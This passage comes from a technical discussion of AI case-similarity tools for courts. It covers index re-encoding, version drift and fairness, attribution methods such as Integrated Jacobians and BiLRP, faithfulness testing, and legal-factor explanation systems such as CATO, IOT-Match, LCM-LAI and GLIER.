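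Zhao and colleagues also argue that no method avoids the work of encoding the archive again if the court eventually wants to retire the old index. It can only spread the work out. In the method that did best in most of their tests, the old index proposes a fixed number of documents for each search, and the new model encodes and reorders them. Each document then keeps its new embedding. The expected share of the archive encoded after m searches is at most:

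1 - (1 - K/N)ᵐ

In an archive the size of Athos's (N = 8.6 million documents), with K = 50 documents proposed per search, 10,000 searches would encode at most 5.6% of the archive on average, and 100,000 searches at most 44%. The real share would be lower, because searches propose popular documents repeatedly. The remaining documents have to be encoded in the background.

During this period, the judge gets results nearly as good as the new model's, as long as the old index returns the right documents. Each search also covers the documents that already have new embeddings, so a case that the old encoder ranked too low can appear once the new model has encoded it, but not before. Zhao and colleagues did not test long documents or languages other than English, so their quality figures may not hold for Portuguese or Chinese judgments.

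Encoding all the cases with the new model before switching to it is simpler to explain to the parties, because the date of a search determines which version of the model it used. This approach takes computing time and storage for two indexes, and the old model stays in use until the switch.

### Fixed versions and equal treatment

A court can also avoid behaviour drift by not updating, but it has to keep the index, the threshold and the text-cleaning steps unchanged as well as the model, because they all affect the score. For example, if Athos's developers had stopped deleting the word "não", the embeddings of many judgments would have changed even with the same trained model.

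The argument for keeping the tool at a fixed version is fairness. Suppose two companies bring the same appeal, one in March and one in May, and the court updates its tool in April. The tool matches the March appeal to a theme, so that appeal waits for the leading decision. The updated tool doesn't match the May appeal to the theme, so that appeal goes ahead on its own. The law was the same on both dates, and neither company can find anything in the statute or the case file that explains the different treatment.

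But a frozen tool applies outdated law. It keeps matching lodgers with tenants after the overruling and has no category for a theme the court created last month. Equal treatment by an outdated tool means everyone gets the same wrong answer. Freezing the tool only until the law changes doesn't solve this, because in a court with many themes the law changes all the time.

The reason for each change seems to matter more than the number of changes. Courts already treat people differently before and after an overruling, and they can justify this by pointing to the ruling. They have no such justification when a judgement changes because of a different random starting point. However, the fairness objection isn't enough to reject every unintended change. In the 1,000 pairs, keeping the old version preserves 60 correct judgements but also 70 wrong ones, and the litigants affected by the wrong ones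 have a claim to equal treatment too.

For pending cases, a court can run both versions and have people read the pairs on which the versions disagree (130 in the example). If the readers judge all 130 correctly, 850 + 130 = 980 judgements are right, compared with 920 for the new version alone. This check misses the 20 pairs that both versions get wrong, and any pair on which both versions rely on a precedent that no longer holds. The court still has to search for those pairs itself whenever the law changes.

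## Tracing a similarity score to passages in the two cases

When two versions of a tool disagree on a pair of cases, anyone reviewing that pair needs to know which passages produced each score. An attribution divides a model's score among the parts of its input. This is simple for BM25, whose score is already a sum of amounts for individual words. An encoder's score is harder to divide, because each word can affect every number in the embedding and the score depends on both texts. Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP are two methods that deal with this. Their developers tested them on images and sentences, not on judgments, so the results are only a rough guide to how they would work in a court.

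### Why a single word has no fixed share

A classifier takes one text, so an attribution method can give each word a value for how far it raised or lowered the output. A similarity score multiplies numbers from one case by numbers from the other, and it makes little sense to credit a product to one of its factors. If 3 × 3 adds 9 to a score, changing either 3 to 0 removes the whole 9. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a survey of such methods, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) conclude that similarity needs second-order attribution, which assigns values to pairs of features, one from each text.

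The invented assault cases show the difference. The pending bar fight Q has the embedding (3, 2, 1), the bar fight B without a self-defence plea has (3, 2, -1), and the farm dispute C with a plea has (0, 2, 1). Their cosines break down as follows:

| | Q with B | Q with C |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 9/14 = 0.64 | 0 |
| Charge | 4/14 = 0.29 | 4/√70 = 0.48 |
| Self-defence | -1/14 = -0.07 | 1/√70 = 0.12 |
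| Cosine | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Q's plea is the same in both columns, but it lowers the score with B and raises the score with C, so no single number for the plea could be right for both. B ranks above C because the setting puts it ahead by 0.64, while the charge and the plea each reduce that lead by 0.19. The reduction from the charge has no legal meaning, since all three cases have the same value for the charge. It occurs because C's embedding is shorter than B's and cosine similarity divides by length.

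Since the dimensions of a real embedding have no names, the attribution has to go back to the text. Suppose Q and B each consist of two passages, and each embedding is the sum of what its passages contribute:

- Q's description of the scene contributes (3, 1, 0) and its self-defence plea (0, 1, 1).
- B's description of the scene contributes (3, 1, 0), and a passage in which the defendant admits to striking first contributes (0, 1, -1).

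Multiplying each passage of Q by each passage of B, and dividing by 14 as before, gives four contributions that add up to 0.86, apart from rounding:

| | B: scene | B: struck first |
|---|---|---|
| Q: scene | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Q: self-defence plea | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Most of the score comes from two descriptions of a bar. The 0.00 arises because the two passages match on the charge but differ on self-defence, and the two amounts cancel out. It does not mean that the encoder ignored the plea. A method that scores only Q's passages would add up each row, giving 0.79 for the scene and 0.07 for the plea. The plea would then appear to make Q more like B, even though B has no such plea.

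### Integrated Jacobians

In a real encoder, the embedding is not a simple sum of what the passages contribute, because the words affect one another inside the model. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, measure how the embedding changes as the input moves gradually from a neutral filler to the real text. The method has five steps:

1. Write the score as a dot product of two encodings, f(a, b) = e(a) · e(b). Here a and b are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens of the two texts inside the model, and e turns each list into an embedding.
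2. Choose a reference input r whose score with any text is zero. Möller and colleagues use a row of padding tokens, the filler that developers add to make texts equally long. They subtract the embedding of this row from every embedding, so that its own becomes zero.
3. Draw a straight path from the reference to the text, x(α) = r + α(a - r), with α running from 0 to 1.
4. At N evenly spaced points on the path, compute the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the embedding changes with each input number. The average of these tables is the integrated Jacobian, J.
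5. Combine the integrated Jacobians of the two texts into a matrix of contributions.

The formula for the last step is:

Aᵢⱼ = (a - rₐ)ᵢ × (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ × (b - r_b)ⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the joint contribution of the i-th input number of one text and the j-th input number of the other to the similarity score. The bracketed terms on either side measure how far each text is from its reference, and the product in the middle measures how strongly the two inputs act on the same dimensions of the embedding. Each token has many input numbers, often 768. Adding up all the entries for a pair of tokens gives one value for that pair.

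A one-number encoder shows why the method needs the whole path. Suppose e(x) = x², the reference is 0 and the text is 3, so the embedding is 9. The slope at the text is 6, and 6 × 3 = 18, which is twice the embedding. The average slope along the path is 3, and 3 × 3 = 9. Averaging over a limited number of points comes close, giving 9.9 with 10 points and 9.02 with 500. In the same way, the integrated Jacobian of a real encoder, multiplied by the distance from the reference, gives the embedding. The score is the dot product of two embeddings written this way, so the entries of the matrix must add up to the score.

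In one example, two sentences are complaints about coffee, one using the words "not" and "good" and the other using "bad". The model gives them a similarity score of 0.82. With 500 steps, the contributions add up to within about 0.001 of that score. The matrix links "not" and "good" to "bad", and "coffee" to "coffee".

Those contributions belong to the model's ninth layer, not to the words as they enter the model. A transformer, the type of network behind most current encoders, processes tokens in a series of layers, and each layer mixes information from the other tokens into each token's numbers. By layer nine, the numbers at the position of "good" may also reflect the "not" before it. Tracing the score further back takes more steps. In the best model that Möller and colleagues tested, 50 steps were enough for an average error of 0.005 at layer nine, but layer seven took 1,000 steps to reach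 0.002. For the earliest layers, the sum had not begun to approach the score after 2,500 steps, the most their equipment allowed. Another model of the same depth had an error of only about 0.01 at the words themselves.

The explanation can also change with the choice of layer. In another pair of sentences, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of one of them. Attributions to layers seven and eleven showed the word lowering the score, but attributions to the output layer did not. A court that receives such a matrix should therefore ask which layer it refers to.

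### Adapting a ready-made encoder

Ready-made encoders usually compare texts by cosine similarity, and they don't give padding an embedding of zero. Both facts prevent the attributions from summing exactly to the similarity score. Möller and colleagues therefore subtracted the reference embedding, replaced the cosine with a plain dot product and trained the encoder further to work with the new score. They then measured the rank correlation between the models' scores and human ratings of sentence similarity, where 100 means the same order. Their best model's correlation fell from 87.6 to 85.9, which they regard as a modest loss. Both figures use cosine similarity, but the exact attribution divides up the dot product, and with that measure the adapted model reached only 82.6.

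Because the adapted encoder has been retrained, it needs a new index and will score some pairs differently from the original. A court could keep the original for searches and use the adapted version only for explanations, but then it would be explaining a score that played no part in the ranking.

The alternative is to leave the encoder alone and accept an approximation. Without the adjustment, the contributions add up to this instead of the score:

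f(a, b) - f(a, r) - f(r, b) + f(r, r)

If padding had the embedding (1, 1, 0) in the invented example, the dot product of Q and B would still be 12, but the pairs would account for only 12 - 5 - 5 + 2 = 4. The other 8 would come from products that involve the padding and could not be attributed to any passage. According to Opitz and colleagues, approximate attributions for unmodified encoders correlate sufficiently with exact ones. Approximate attributions may therefore be good enough for finding the passages that matter most to a score, but they don't justify telling a judge that a certain passage accounts for 40% of it.

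### BiLRP

BiLRP needs neither a padding reference nor a path. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed it for images, and Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted it to text encoders. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a model's output and passes it back one layer at a time. At each layer, it divides the amount among the neurons, the model's small computing units, in proportion to what they contributed:

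Rⱼ = Σₖ (qⱼₖ / Σⱼ qⱼₖ) × Rₖ

Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k in the upper layer, qⱼₖ is the amount neuron j in the layer below contributed to neuron k, and Rⱼ is the total relevance that neuron j receives. If three neurons contributed 6, 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they receive relevance of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 from it.

BiLRP repeats this for every dimension of the embedding and for both texts. For each dimension m, it multiplies the relevance of each token i in one text by the relevance of each token i′ in the other, and then it adds up the results over all h dimensions:

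Rᵢᵢ′ = Σₘ Rᵢₘ × Rᵢ′ₘ

The table of passages in Q and B is calculated the same way. Q's setting number, 3, is assigned entirely to the description of the scene, its charge number is split evenly between the two passages, and its self-defence number is assigned to the plea. Multiplying these by B's values and adding up the three dimensions gives 10, 1, 1 and 0. Dividing each by 14 gives the entries in the table.

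The simplest version of this method uses only gradients, the slopes of the embedding at the input text. Gradients are noisy in deep networks, so Eberle and colleagues gave extra weight to positive contributions when propagating relevance back through the network. Vasileiou and Eberle had to make a different change for transformers. A transformer's attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others, and they also depend on the words. BiLRP treats these weights as constants, because otherwise the relevance would no longer add up from layer to layer. A word that affects the score by redirecting attention therefore receives no relevance for that effect. This could matter for a word like "unless", if the encoder uses it mainly to change how other words are combined.

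The contributions also don't add up exactly to the score. Eberle and colleagues prove that they do for a simple type of network without biases, which are constants a network adds whatever its input. Text encoders normally have biases, and the part of the score that comes from them can't be assigned to any word. More computation reduces the error of integrated Jacobians but can't remove this gap.

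### Cost and readability for long judgments

For an encoder with 768 dimensions, the methods compare as follows:

| | Integrated Jacobians | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | a neutral reference; an adapted encoder for an exact sum | a propagation rule for each type of layer |
| Sum of contributions | approaches the adapted encoder's score as the steps increase | differs from the score by the share of the biases |
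| Backward passes for one pair | 1,536 per step, so 76,800 for 50 steps | 1,536 |

A backward pass is one calculation from the embedding back to the input. Developers can run many passes in parallel, so the time does not grow in proportion to their number. Vasileiou and Eberle needed about two minutes to explain a pair with BiLRP on a 12 GB graphics card that was already old at the time. At that speed, explaining a list of ten cases would take about twenty minutes. Because BiLRP handles the two texts separately, a tool can reuse the pending case's results for all ten candidates, which saves 45% of the passes.

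Memory may be the bigger obstacle for integrated Jacobians. The Jacobian has a row for each dimension of the embedding and a column for each input number. For a text of 512 tokens, with 768 numbers per token, it has about 302 million entries and takes up 1.2 GB at the usual precision. A judgment of 5,000 tokens would need nearly 12 GB, and the method requires a Jacobian for each of the two cases.

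A court can't use either method if its supplier hosts the encoder and returns only embeddings. The methods also don't apply directly to Doc2Vec, which Athos uses, because Doc2Vec finds a new document's embedding by repeatedly adjusting it instead of passing the text through layers.

Even if the calculation is feasible, nobody can read the result in full. Two sentences of ten words each form 100 word pairs, while two judgments of 3,800 words each, the average length in the EU court dataset, form more than 14 million. A tool would have to select the largest contributions, and experiments by Möller and colleagues suggest that this is risky. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the top 5% of contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Many contributions are negative, so the largest ones can add up to far more than the score or even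 to less than zero. Bringing the standard deviation below 5 percentage points required including at least 78% of all word pairs. Judgments may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be easier.

A tool can instead add up the word pairs within each pair of paragraphs. A case with 40 paragraphs and one with 60 then form 2,400 pairs, and the total stays the same. But contributions of opposite sign can cancel within a pair of paragraphs, as they did for the plea in the bar fight, so the tool should report positive and negative amounts separately. Opitz and colleagues suspect that word-level attributions for long documents may need a further layer of explanation. Tools that split cases into segments and keep the highest score are easier to explain, since the explanation need only cover the segment that produced it. It must still make clear to the judge that the rest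 of the case had no effect on its score.

### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what the model relied on. A correct total does not establish faithfulness, because a matrix that credited the entire 0.86 to the word "the" in both cases would also have the right total. Möller and colleagues, however, argue that their attributions are faithful because they sum exactly to the score. Opitz and colleagues, with Möller as second author, are more cautious. They cite impossibility results that other researchers published in 2024 and advise against treating any attribution as the one true explanation of a score.

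One way to test faithfulness is to build a model for which the right explanation is known. Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, and BiLRP's contributions came closer to the actual matches than those of three simpler methods. Vasileiou and Eberle trained a text model to count the nouns that two sentences share. BiLRP scored 0.81, where 1 is complete agreement with the true noun pairs, compared with 0.67 for a direct comparison of the token embeddings and 0.62 for the gradient-only version. Counting shared nouns is far simpler than comparing judgments, so a method that passes this test could still fail on a court's encoder.

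Deletion tests work on any model. The tester removes the passages with the highest contributions, recomputes the score, and checks whether it falls more than it does after removing random passages of the same length. Vasileiou and Eberle instead started from an empty sequence, added tokens in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the embedding approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP's order worked best in every combination of model and dataset they compared.

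But they tested only one sentence at a time, after summing each token's contributions over all the tokens of the other sentence. A method could therefore pick the right words in each text, pair them wrongly and still pass. The pairing matters to a judge because it shows which part of the earlier case the tool matched with the plea.

The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. In the invented example, the setting contributes 0.64 to the score of Q and B. If the tester deletes the setting from Q alone, the score falls from 0.86 to 0.36, a drop of 0.50. Deleting it from both cases lowers the score to 0.60, a drop of 0.26. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Deleting a passage changes the length of the embedding as well as the match, while the breakdown of the original score holds the length fixed.

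Deleting passages from judgments raises two more difficulties. Judgments often state an important fact several times, in the summary, the findings and the reasons, so deleting one mention may hardly change the score even if the tool relies heavily on the fact. A judgment with missing passages is also unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because the text is unusual, regardless of what was deleted. Replacing a passage with a plausible alternative partly avoids the second problem, but someone has to write the alternative.

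### What an exact attribution leaves out

Möller and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies which pairs matter to a prediction, but not why they matter. In the bar fight, the 0.64 for the setting describes the calculation exactly, but only someone who knows the law of self-defence can tell that the tool gave too much weight to the bar.

Some features that raise a similarity score are obviously irrelevant, and attribution can reveal them quickly. Eberle and colleagues found that an image model judged two video frames of a footballer similar partly because of the corner flag behind him. Vasileiou and Eberle examined an encoder that averages its token embeddings and had no training on similarity. The largest positive contribution to similarity came from the markers that end each text, which carry no content. If a court's tool matched judgments on their letterhead or closing formula,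 attributions for a few pairs could reveal this without any labels.

Matches on legally relevant words are harder to assess. Suppose two loan cases both mention a written acknowledgment of the debt. The acknowledgment matters mainly if the lenders sued too late, but the attribution can give the match the same large share of the score even if they sued in time.

A passage can also be relevant but support the opposite outcome. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, applied two attribution methods for single texts to a model that predicts violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. In a dispute about access to a child, the model correctly predicted that the court would reject the claim of an unfair trial. The paragraph that one method ranked highest fits that result, because it describes a domestic court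 dismissing the father's request after he failed to submit the required documents. The paragraph ranked second describes another person's refusal to cooperate with supervised visits, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues read as support for the father's claim. A judge who saw both paragraphs highlighted would not know whether either had moved the prediction towards or away from a violation.

They also compared the attributions with the paragraphs of fact that the court referred to in its reasons. The correlations were close to zero, between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value. The model may have relied on other paragraphs, or the attributions may have been inaccurate, and the correlations can't distinguish between the two. A program identified the court's references, which probably added errors.

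Staliūnaitė and colleagues then removed information about legal concepts from the model's internal representation and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. They conclude that the model doesn't depend on such concepts. However, the largest fall in F1 was 0.26, which is not small, and only 373 cases in one set and 735 in the other had the necessary annotations, so the test could have missed a real effect. The test also concerns outcome prediction, so it provides little evidence about whether a similarity encoder uses legal concepts.

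An attribution covers only the text that reached the model. If truncation has removed the decisive fact, the contributions of the remaining passages will still add up exactly to the similarity score, and they will not show that a fact is missing.

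## Explaining similarity in legal terms

An attribution can trace a similarity score to passages in the two cases, but it doesn't show whether those passages matter in law. A legal explanation identifies what the cases have in common, such as a defence or an element of the crime, and how they differ.

### Whether a judge needs the prediction or the reasons

Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, ask what a judge learns from a program that predicts how a court will decide. Suppose the program predicts that a claim will fail, and 80% of such predictions on test cases were right. Bex and Prakken argue that the judge cannot conclude from this that another competent judge would reject the claim with a probability of 80%.

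Applying the 80% figure to new cases assumes that judges still decide on the same grounds, that the mix of cases has not changed, and that the program got its test cases right for the right reasons. Even then, the figure describes a class of cases, while the judge has read the file and knows far more about the case at hand. Bex and Prakken compare the situation to an urn with 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. Someone who knows nothing else should expect to draw a red ball. But if the blue balls went in last, a ball taken from the top will probably be blue.

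They conclude that the judge should ignore the prediction and consider only its legal justification, if it has one. A justification in terms of legally relevant factors can show the judge something they missed, as a journal article can. A program that predicts from word patterns, or from facts such as the date and which lower court heard the case, can't provide such a justification.

Bex and Prakken distinguish predicting judges' decisions from diagnosing skin cancer, in response to the objection that doctors consult programs that recognise the disease better than they do. They argue that the doctor and the program perform the same task, and that examination under a microscope can show which was right. A judge decides a case, while the program predicts what a judge would decide, so a correct prediction of a legally wrong decision counts as a success.

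Their conclusion seems slightly too strong. A judge who has read the whole file may still have overlooked something, so a contrary prediction from a program that is usually right is some reason to reread it. But the judge can't learn from the prediction alone what to look for. In a follow-up, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken concede that always following predictions might reduce errors in the long run, much as a bank limits its losses by relying on statistics about classes of borrowers. A court that did this would have to stop deciding each case on its particulars, which they regard as a choice for legal policy.

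### From predictions to similarity scores

Much of this argument also applies to similarity scores. Suppose lawyers agree with 90% of the matches a tool reports, and the tool matches two loan cases. If the judge can see that one borrower claims the money was a gift while the other says the lender sued too late, the 90% agreement rate is no reason to treat the cases alike.

But a similarity tool also gives the judge the earlier judgment, which contains that court's reasons. The judge can check a match by reading the two cases, but can check a prediction only by deciding the case. A similarity score without an explanation can therefore be useful for suggesting what to read. A legal explanation is more important when people act on a match without reading the other case. For example, an official who confirms a theme match needs to see which question the appeal supposedly raises.

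Bex and Prakken write that "just showing similar cases is not yet a genuine legal explanation". The judgment in a similar case gives the reasons for its outcome, but doesn't explain why the tool matched it with the pending case.

### Comparing cases by their factors

A factor is a legally relevant fact pattern that favours one side. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s, and CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley built in the 1990s to teach law students to argue from cases, apply this idea to American trade secrets law. In a typical dispute, a company claims that a competitor misused its confidential information. These invented cases use factors like CATO's:

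| Factor | Favours | Pending case | Valve case | Glue case | Lens case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner took security measures | owner | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Competitor signed a confidentiality agreement | owner | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Competitor bribed an employee | owner | no | no | yes | no |
| Owner revealed the information in negotiations | competitor | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Product is easy to copy by taking it apart | competitor | no | yes | no | no |
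| Owner told outsiders | competitor | no | no | no | yes |
| Winner | | ? | owner | owner | competitor |

The owner in the pending case might cite the Glue case, because the two cases share three factors and the owner won. The competitor can distinguish it by pointing to the bribe, which made the owner's position stronger there than it is now. The competitor can also cite the Lens case as a counterexample, since it shares those three factors and the owner lost. The owner can distinguish that case because the owner there had told outsiders.

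CATO also links factors to more general legal issues, which lets a lawyer argue that a distinction matters little. For example, the bribe and the confidentiality agreement both bear on whether the competitor acted wrongfully, so the agreement may make up for the missing bribe.

The Valve case is harder for the competitor to answer. It differs from the pending case in two respects, and both make the owner's position stronger now: there is a confidentiality agreement, and the product is not easy to copy. If the owner won then, the owner should win now all the more. This is a fortiori reasoning, which John Horty's later work on precedent states as an exact rule. The side that won the earlier case should win the new one if:

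W(earlier) ⊆ W(new) and L(new) ⊆ L(earlier)

W is the set of factors that favour the earlier winner, L is the set that favours the earlier loser, and ⊆ means that every factor in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The Valve case meets both conditions. The Glue case fails the first because the pending case involves no bribe. The Lens case also fails the first, because the owner in the pending case told no outsiders.

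A similarity score can give the opposite ranking. If a tool divides the number of shared factors by the number of factors present in either case, the Glue and Lens cases each score 3/4 and the Valve case scores 2/4. The two cases with opposite outcomes tie for first, and the one that settles the dispute comes last, because the score counts every difference equally, whichever side it favours. Both this score and cosine similarity give the same result whichever case comes first, but the a fortiori rule does not. The Valve case settles the pending case, but a win for the owner in the pending case would not have settled the Valve case.

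Factors have their own limits. The rule does not determine the outcome when some differences favour one side and some the other, which is common. Yes-or-no factors also do not distinguish an owner who told one outsider from an owner who told a hundred, although HYPO can record such differences of degree. And the comparison leaves out a decisive fact if it is not on the list of factors.

Using factors does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Bex and Prakken cite factor-based programs that predicted trade secrets outcomes with up to 88% and 92% accuracy, while programs based on the text of European human rights cases reached about 75% to 80%. These figures come from different courts and tasks, so they don't show that factors work better. The factor-based programs also had an advantage because their cases were already described in legally relevant terms.

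### The cost of assigning factors

To produce those descriptions, experts first agree on a list of factors for an area of law and then read every case. If an expert needed only ten minutes for each of the 2.3 million cases in Brazil's Athos, describing them all would take about 383,000 hours, or more than 200 working years. Describing the cases in China's curated database is more realistic, because it has only one or two per legal issue. When a change in the law introduces a new factor, experts may have to go back through the old cases.

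Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Vital is the Jurisprudential Relevance*, give this cost as a reason for learning legal relevance from statutes instead of expert labels. They add that hand-made labels tend to suit only one legal system.

A language model can assign factors more cheaply, as GPT-4o did for the Korean benchmark LEGAR BENCH. But a single error can reverse the result of the a fortiori rule. If the model missed that the owner in the pending case had told outsiders, the Valve case would wrongly appear to settle the dispute.

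### Aligning sentences with IOT-Match

IOT-Match uses sentences from the two cases as reasons for or against a match. To train it, Yu, Chen and colleagues built ELAM, a dataset of 5,000 pairs of Chinese criminal cases about obstructing the administration of public order (*Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction*, 2022). Legal experts labelled each sentence as a key circumstance, an element of the crime, a focus of the dispute or none of these. They also marked which sentences in the two cases correspond, graded each pair as a match, partial match or mismatch, and explained the grade in their own words.

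The model works in six steps:

1. An encoder produces an embedding of each sentence, and a classifier predicts its legal label.
2. The model calculates a cost for pairing each sentence of one case with each sentence of the other. The cost rises with the distance between their embeddings and falls if they have the same legal label.
3. It finds the cheapest way to pair the sentences of the two cases overall.
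4. Pairs with a weight above a threshold become reasons for a match, and the remaining labelled sentences become reasons against one.
5. Three language models each write an explanation, one for a match, one for a partial match and one for a mismatch.
6. A final classifier uses the extracted sentences and the three explanations to choose a grade. The system then outputs the explanation written for that grade.

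Step 3 is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. If the cases have M and N sentences, the model minimises:

Σₘ Σₙ aₘₙ × cₘₙ

Here cₘₙ is the cost of pairing sentence m with sentence n, and aₘₙ is the weight the model gives that pair. The weights for each sentence in the first case must add up to 1/M, and those for each sentence in the second to 1/N. The full model adds a term that spreads the weights more evenly and speeds up the calculation. "Inverse" refers to the training, in which the model learns costs that reproduce the experts' alignments.

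Suppose each of two cases has one sentence about the scene and one about a plea of self-defence. Based on the embeddings alone, matching scene with scene or plea with plea has a cost of 3 per pair, while matching a scene with a plea has a cost of 2, perhaps because both sentences mention a bottle. Each pair has a weight of 1/2, so the total cost is 3 for the like-with-like pairing and 2 for the mixed pairing, and the model picks the mixed one. If a shared legal label lowers a pair's cost by 2, the like-with-like total falls to 1, and the model compares plea with plea. But all of each sentence's weight must be assigned, so a plea without a counterpart may still be paired with an unrelated sentence.

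IOT-Match graded 73.9% of the 500 ELAM test pairs correctly, compared with 71.9% for the best earlier method, a difference of about ten pairs. On a second dataset, of private loan cases, it reached 82.0% against 73.3%. However, a program assigned the grades in that dataset by counting shared tags, so this larger gain is weaker evidence of agreement with lawyers.

The explanation helps to produce the grade, because the final classifier receives only the extracted sentences and the generated explanations. To test how much each contributes, Yu and colleagues varied the classifier's input on ELAM:

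| Input | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| Extracted sentences | 70.4% | 73.9% |
| All other sentences | 65.0% | 70.0% |

They conclude that the extracted sentences are faithful. The table shows that these sentences carry useful information, but the other sentences alone still gave 65.0%. The language models wrote the explanations from the extracted sentences, so adding the explanations also brought back some of what had been removed. Accuracy across a test set doesn't show which sentence decided a particular pair. Extraction may not narrow the text much, because on average about 12 of a case's 16 sentences have a legal label in ELAM.

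### Checking the match against the explanation

A system can also produce the match and the explanation separately and then check whether they agree. *An interpretable similar case matching framework for legal applications* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses four modules. The first selects the sentences that state the dispute, the essential facts or the circumstances. The second uses these sentences to grade the pair of cases as a match, partial match or mismatch. The third looks for corresponding sentences in the two cases. The fourth resolves conflicts, and changes a match or partial match to a mismatch if the third found no corresponding sentences.

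Lin and colleagues tested the framework on 1,000 labelled pairs from a 2022 Chinese legal AI competition. Its best version scored 76.9, compared with 43.9 for the organisers' baseline. The overall score averages one score for grades, which rose from 65.4 to 71.7, and another for explanations, which rose from 22.4 to 82.1. Better explanations therefore accounted for about 90% of the improvement.

One of their examples shows that a system can match two cases correctly but explain the match poorly. Both the framework and the baseline correctly matched two cases about organising illegal blood sales. But the baseline's explanation paired the first three sentences of one judgment, in order, with the first three of the other, and only one of these pairs was right.

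The explanation affects the grade only through the conflict rule, which overrides a match when no sentences correspond. This rule raised the score for grades by between 0.7 and 1.5 points, depending on the version. It never changes a mismatch, however many sentences correspond. It also lets a match stand if the only corresponding sentences say that both defendants confessed, which may have little to do with the disputed point. When the rule changes a grade, the absence of corresponding sentences is the real reason for the result. Otherwise, a grade can agree with its explanation without being based on it, because the grading module may have relied on something else in the selected sentences.

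### Comparing sentences through statute articles

Xu and colleagues' proposed model, LCM-LAI, compares sentences by the statute articles they relate to. In their example, police find methamphetamine and ketamine in a safe in a rented house. One candidate case involves guns in a safe in a rented house, and the other a bag of methamphetamine in the front compartment of an electric bicycle. The wording of the gun case is closer, but the bicycle case falls under the same article on drug possession.

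The model scores how strongly each sentence relates to every article on a list, then compares two sentences by taking the cosine between their sets of scores. Suppose the scores for the drug and gun articles are (5, 1) for the pending case's sentence, (1, 5) for the gun sentence and (4, 1) for the bicycle sentence. The pending case's sentence then has a cosine of 0.38 with the gun sentence and above 0.99 with the bicycle sentence.

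The model learns these numbers by predicting which articles past judgments applied. Earlier work by other researchers required the articles that apply to the pending case as input. Xu and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because judges usually search for similar cases before they decide which articles apply. LCM-LAI needs only the facts of the pending case.

LCM-LAI's rankings were measured by mean average precision (MAP), which is higher the closer the relevant cases are to the top of the list. On LeCaRD, a dataset of Chinese criminal cases, LCM-LAI scored 56.7 out of 100, compared with 53.9 for the best earlier method. On LeCaRDv2, the scores were 91.3 and 90.3. The model accepts at most 15 sentences per case, while LeCaRD cases average 98, so it compares many judgments without most of their text.

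The comparison by articles is only one input to the score. LCM-LAI also compares the sentences by their ordinary embeddings, and further layers of the network mix the results. A tool could truthfully report that two sentences relate to the same article, but not that this is why the cases matched.

The model also can't use an article that is missing from its list. Xu and colleagues kept only articles that applied to at least ten cases in a dataset, which left 54 for LeCaRD and 86 for LeCaRDv2. If a defendant relies on a rare defence, the article for it may not be on the list. Even a shared article is less specific than a factor. For example, the drug article doesn't distinguish a defendant who knew what was in the safe from one who says a tenant left it there.

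### Inferring the charge and its elements first

*GLIER* proposes a model that infers the charge and the elements of the crime from the facts of the pending case before it scores any candidate cases. For a fight in a restaurant, it might infer the charge of affray and five elements: a joint intentional act, an armed brawl, several participants, disruption of public order and minor injuries.

To create training data, the language model ChatGLM extracts four to six elements from each past case, with instructions to leave out the sentence. A smaller model then learns to write the charge and elements when given only the facts. A filter removes any terms that are not on a fixed list. A small neural network calculates the score from five numbers:

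- the model's confidence in the charge it inferred;
- its confidence in the elements;
- whether the candidate has the same charge (1 or 0);
- the share of the inferred elements that the candidate also has, which is 3/5 if three of the five match;
- the BM25 score for shared words, divided by the highest BM25 score among the candidates.

The two confidence values are the same for every candidate, so they can only change how much the other three numbers count. These three are easy to show to a judge, and they feed directly into the score. But removing different numbers from the calculation shows that they matter to very different degrees. On LeCaRDv2, the MAP scores were:

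| Information used | MAP |
|---|---|
| All five numbers | 76.6 |
| No elements | 73.6 |
| No charge | 60.2 |
| No BM25 score | 50.2 |
| BM25 score only | 58.4 |

A judge would probably learn most from the list of shared elements, but the list adds only three points. Most of the score comes from the charge and the wording. Letting the judge enter the charge would avoid one source of error.

The model scores slightly higher on LeCaRDv2 (76.6 against 76.2) than KELLER, an earlier system that has a language model rewrite each case as pairs of crimes and facts. On LeCaRD, KELLER has the higher MAP, 61.8 against 58.6, but the new model places at least one relevant case among the first three results for 95.5% of queries, against 83.8% for KELLER. The new model's 95.5% corresponds to 21 of 22 test queries, but no whole number out of 22 gives 83.8%, so KELLER's figure probably comes from other queries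 or an average of several runs. These MAP scores also cannot be compared with those for LCM-LAI, because BM25 alone scored 84.4 on LeCaRDv2 in the LCM-LAI test and 58.4 in this one.

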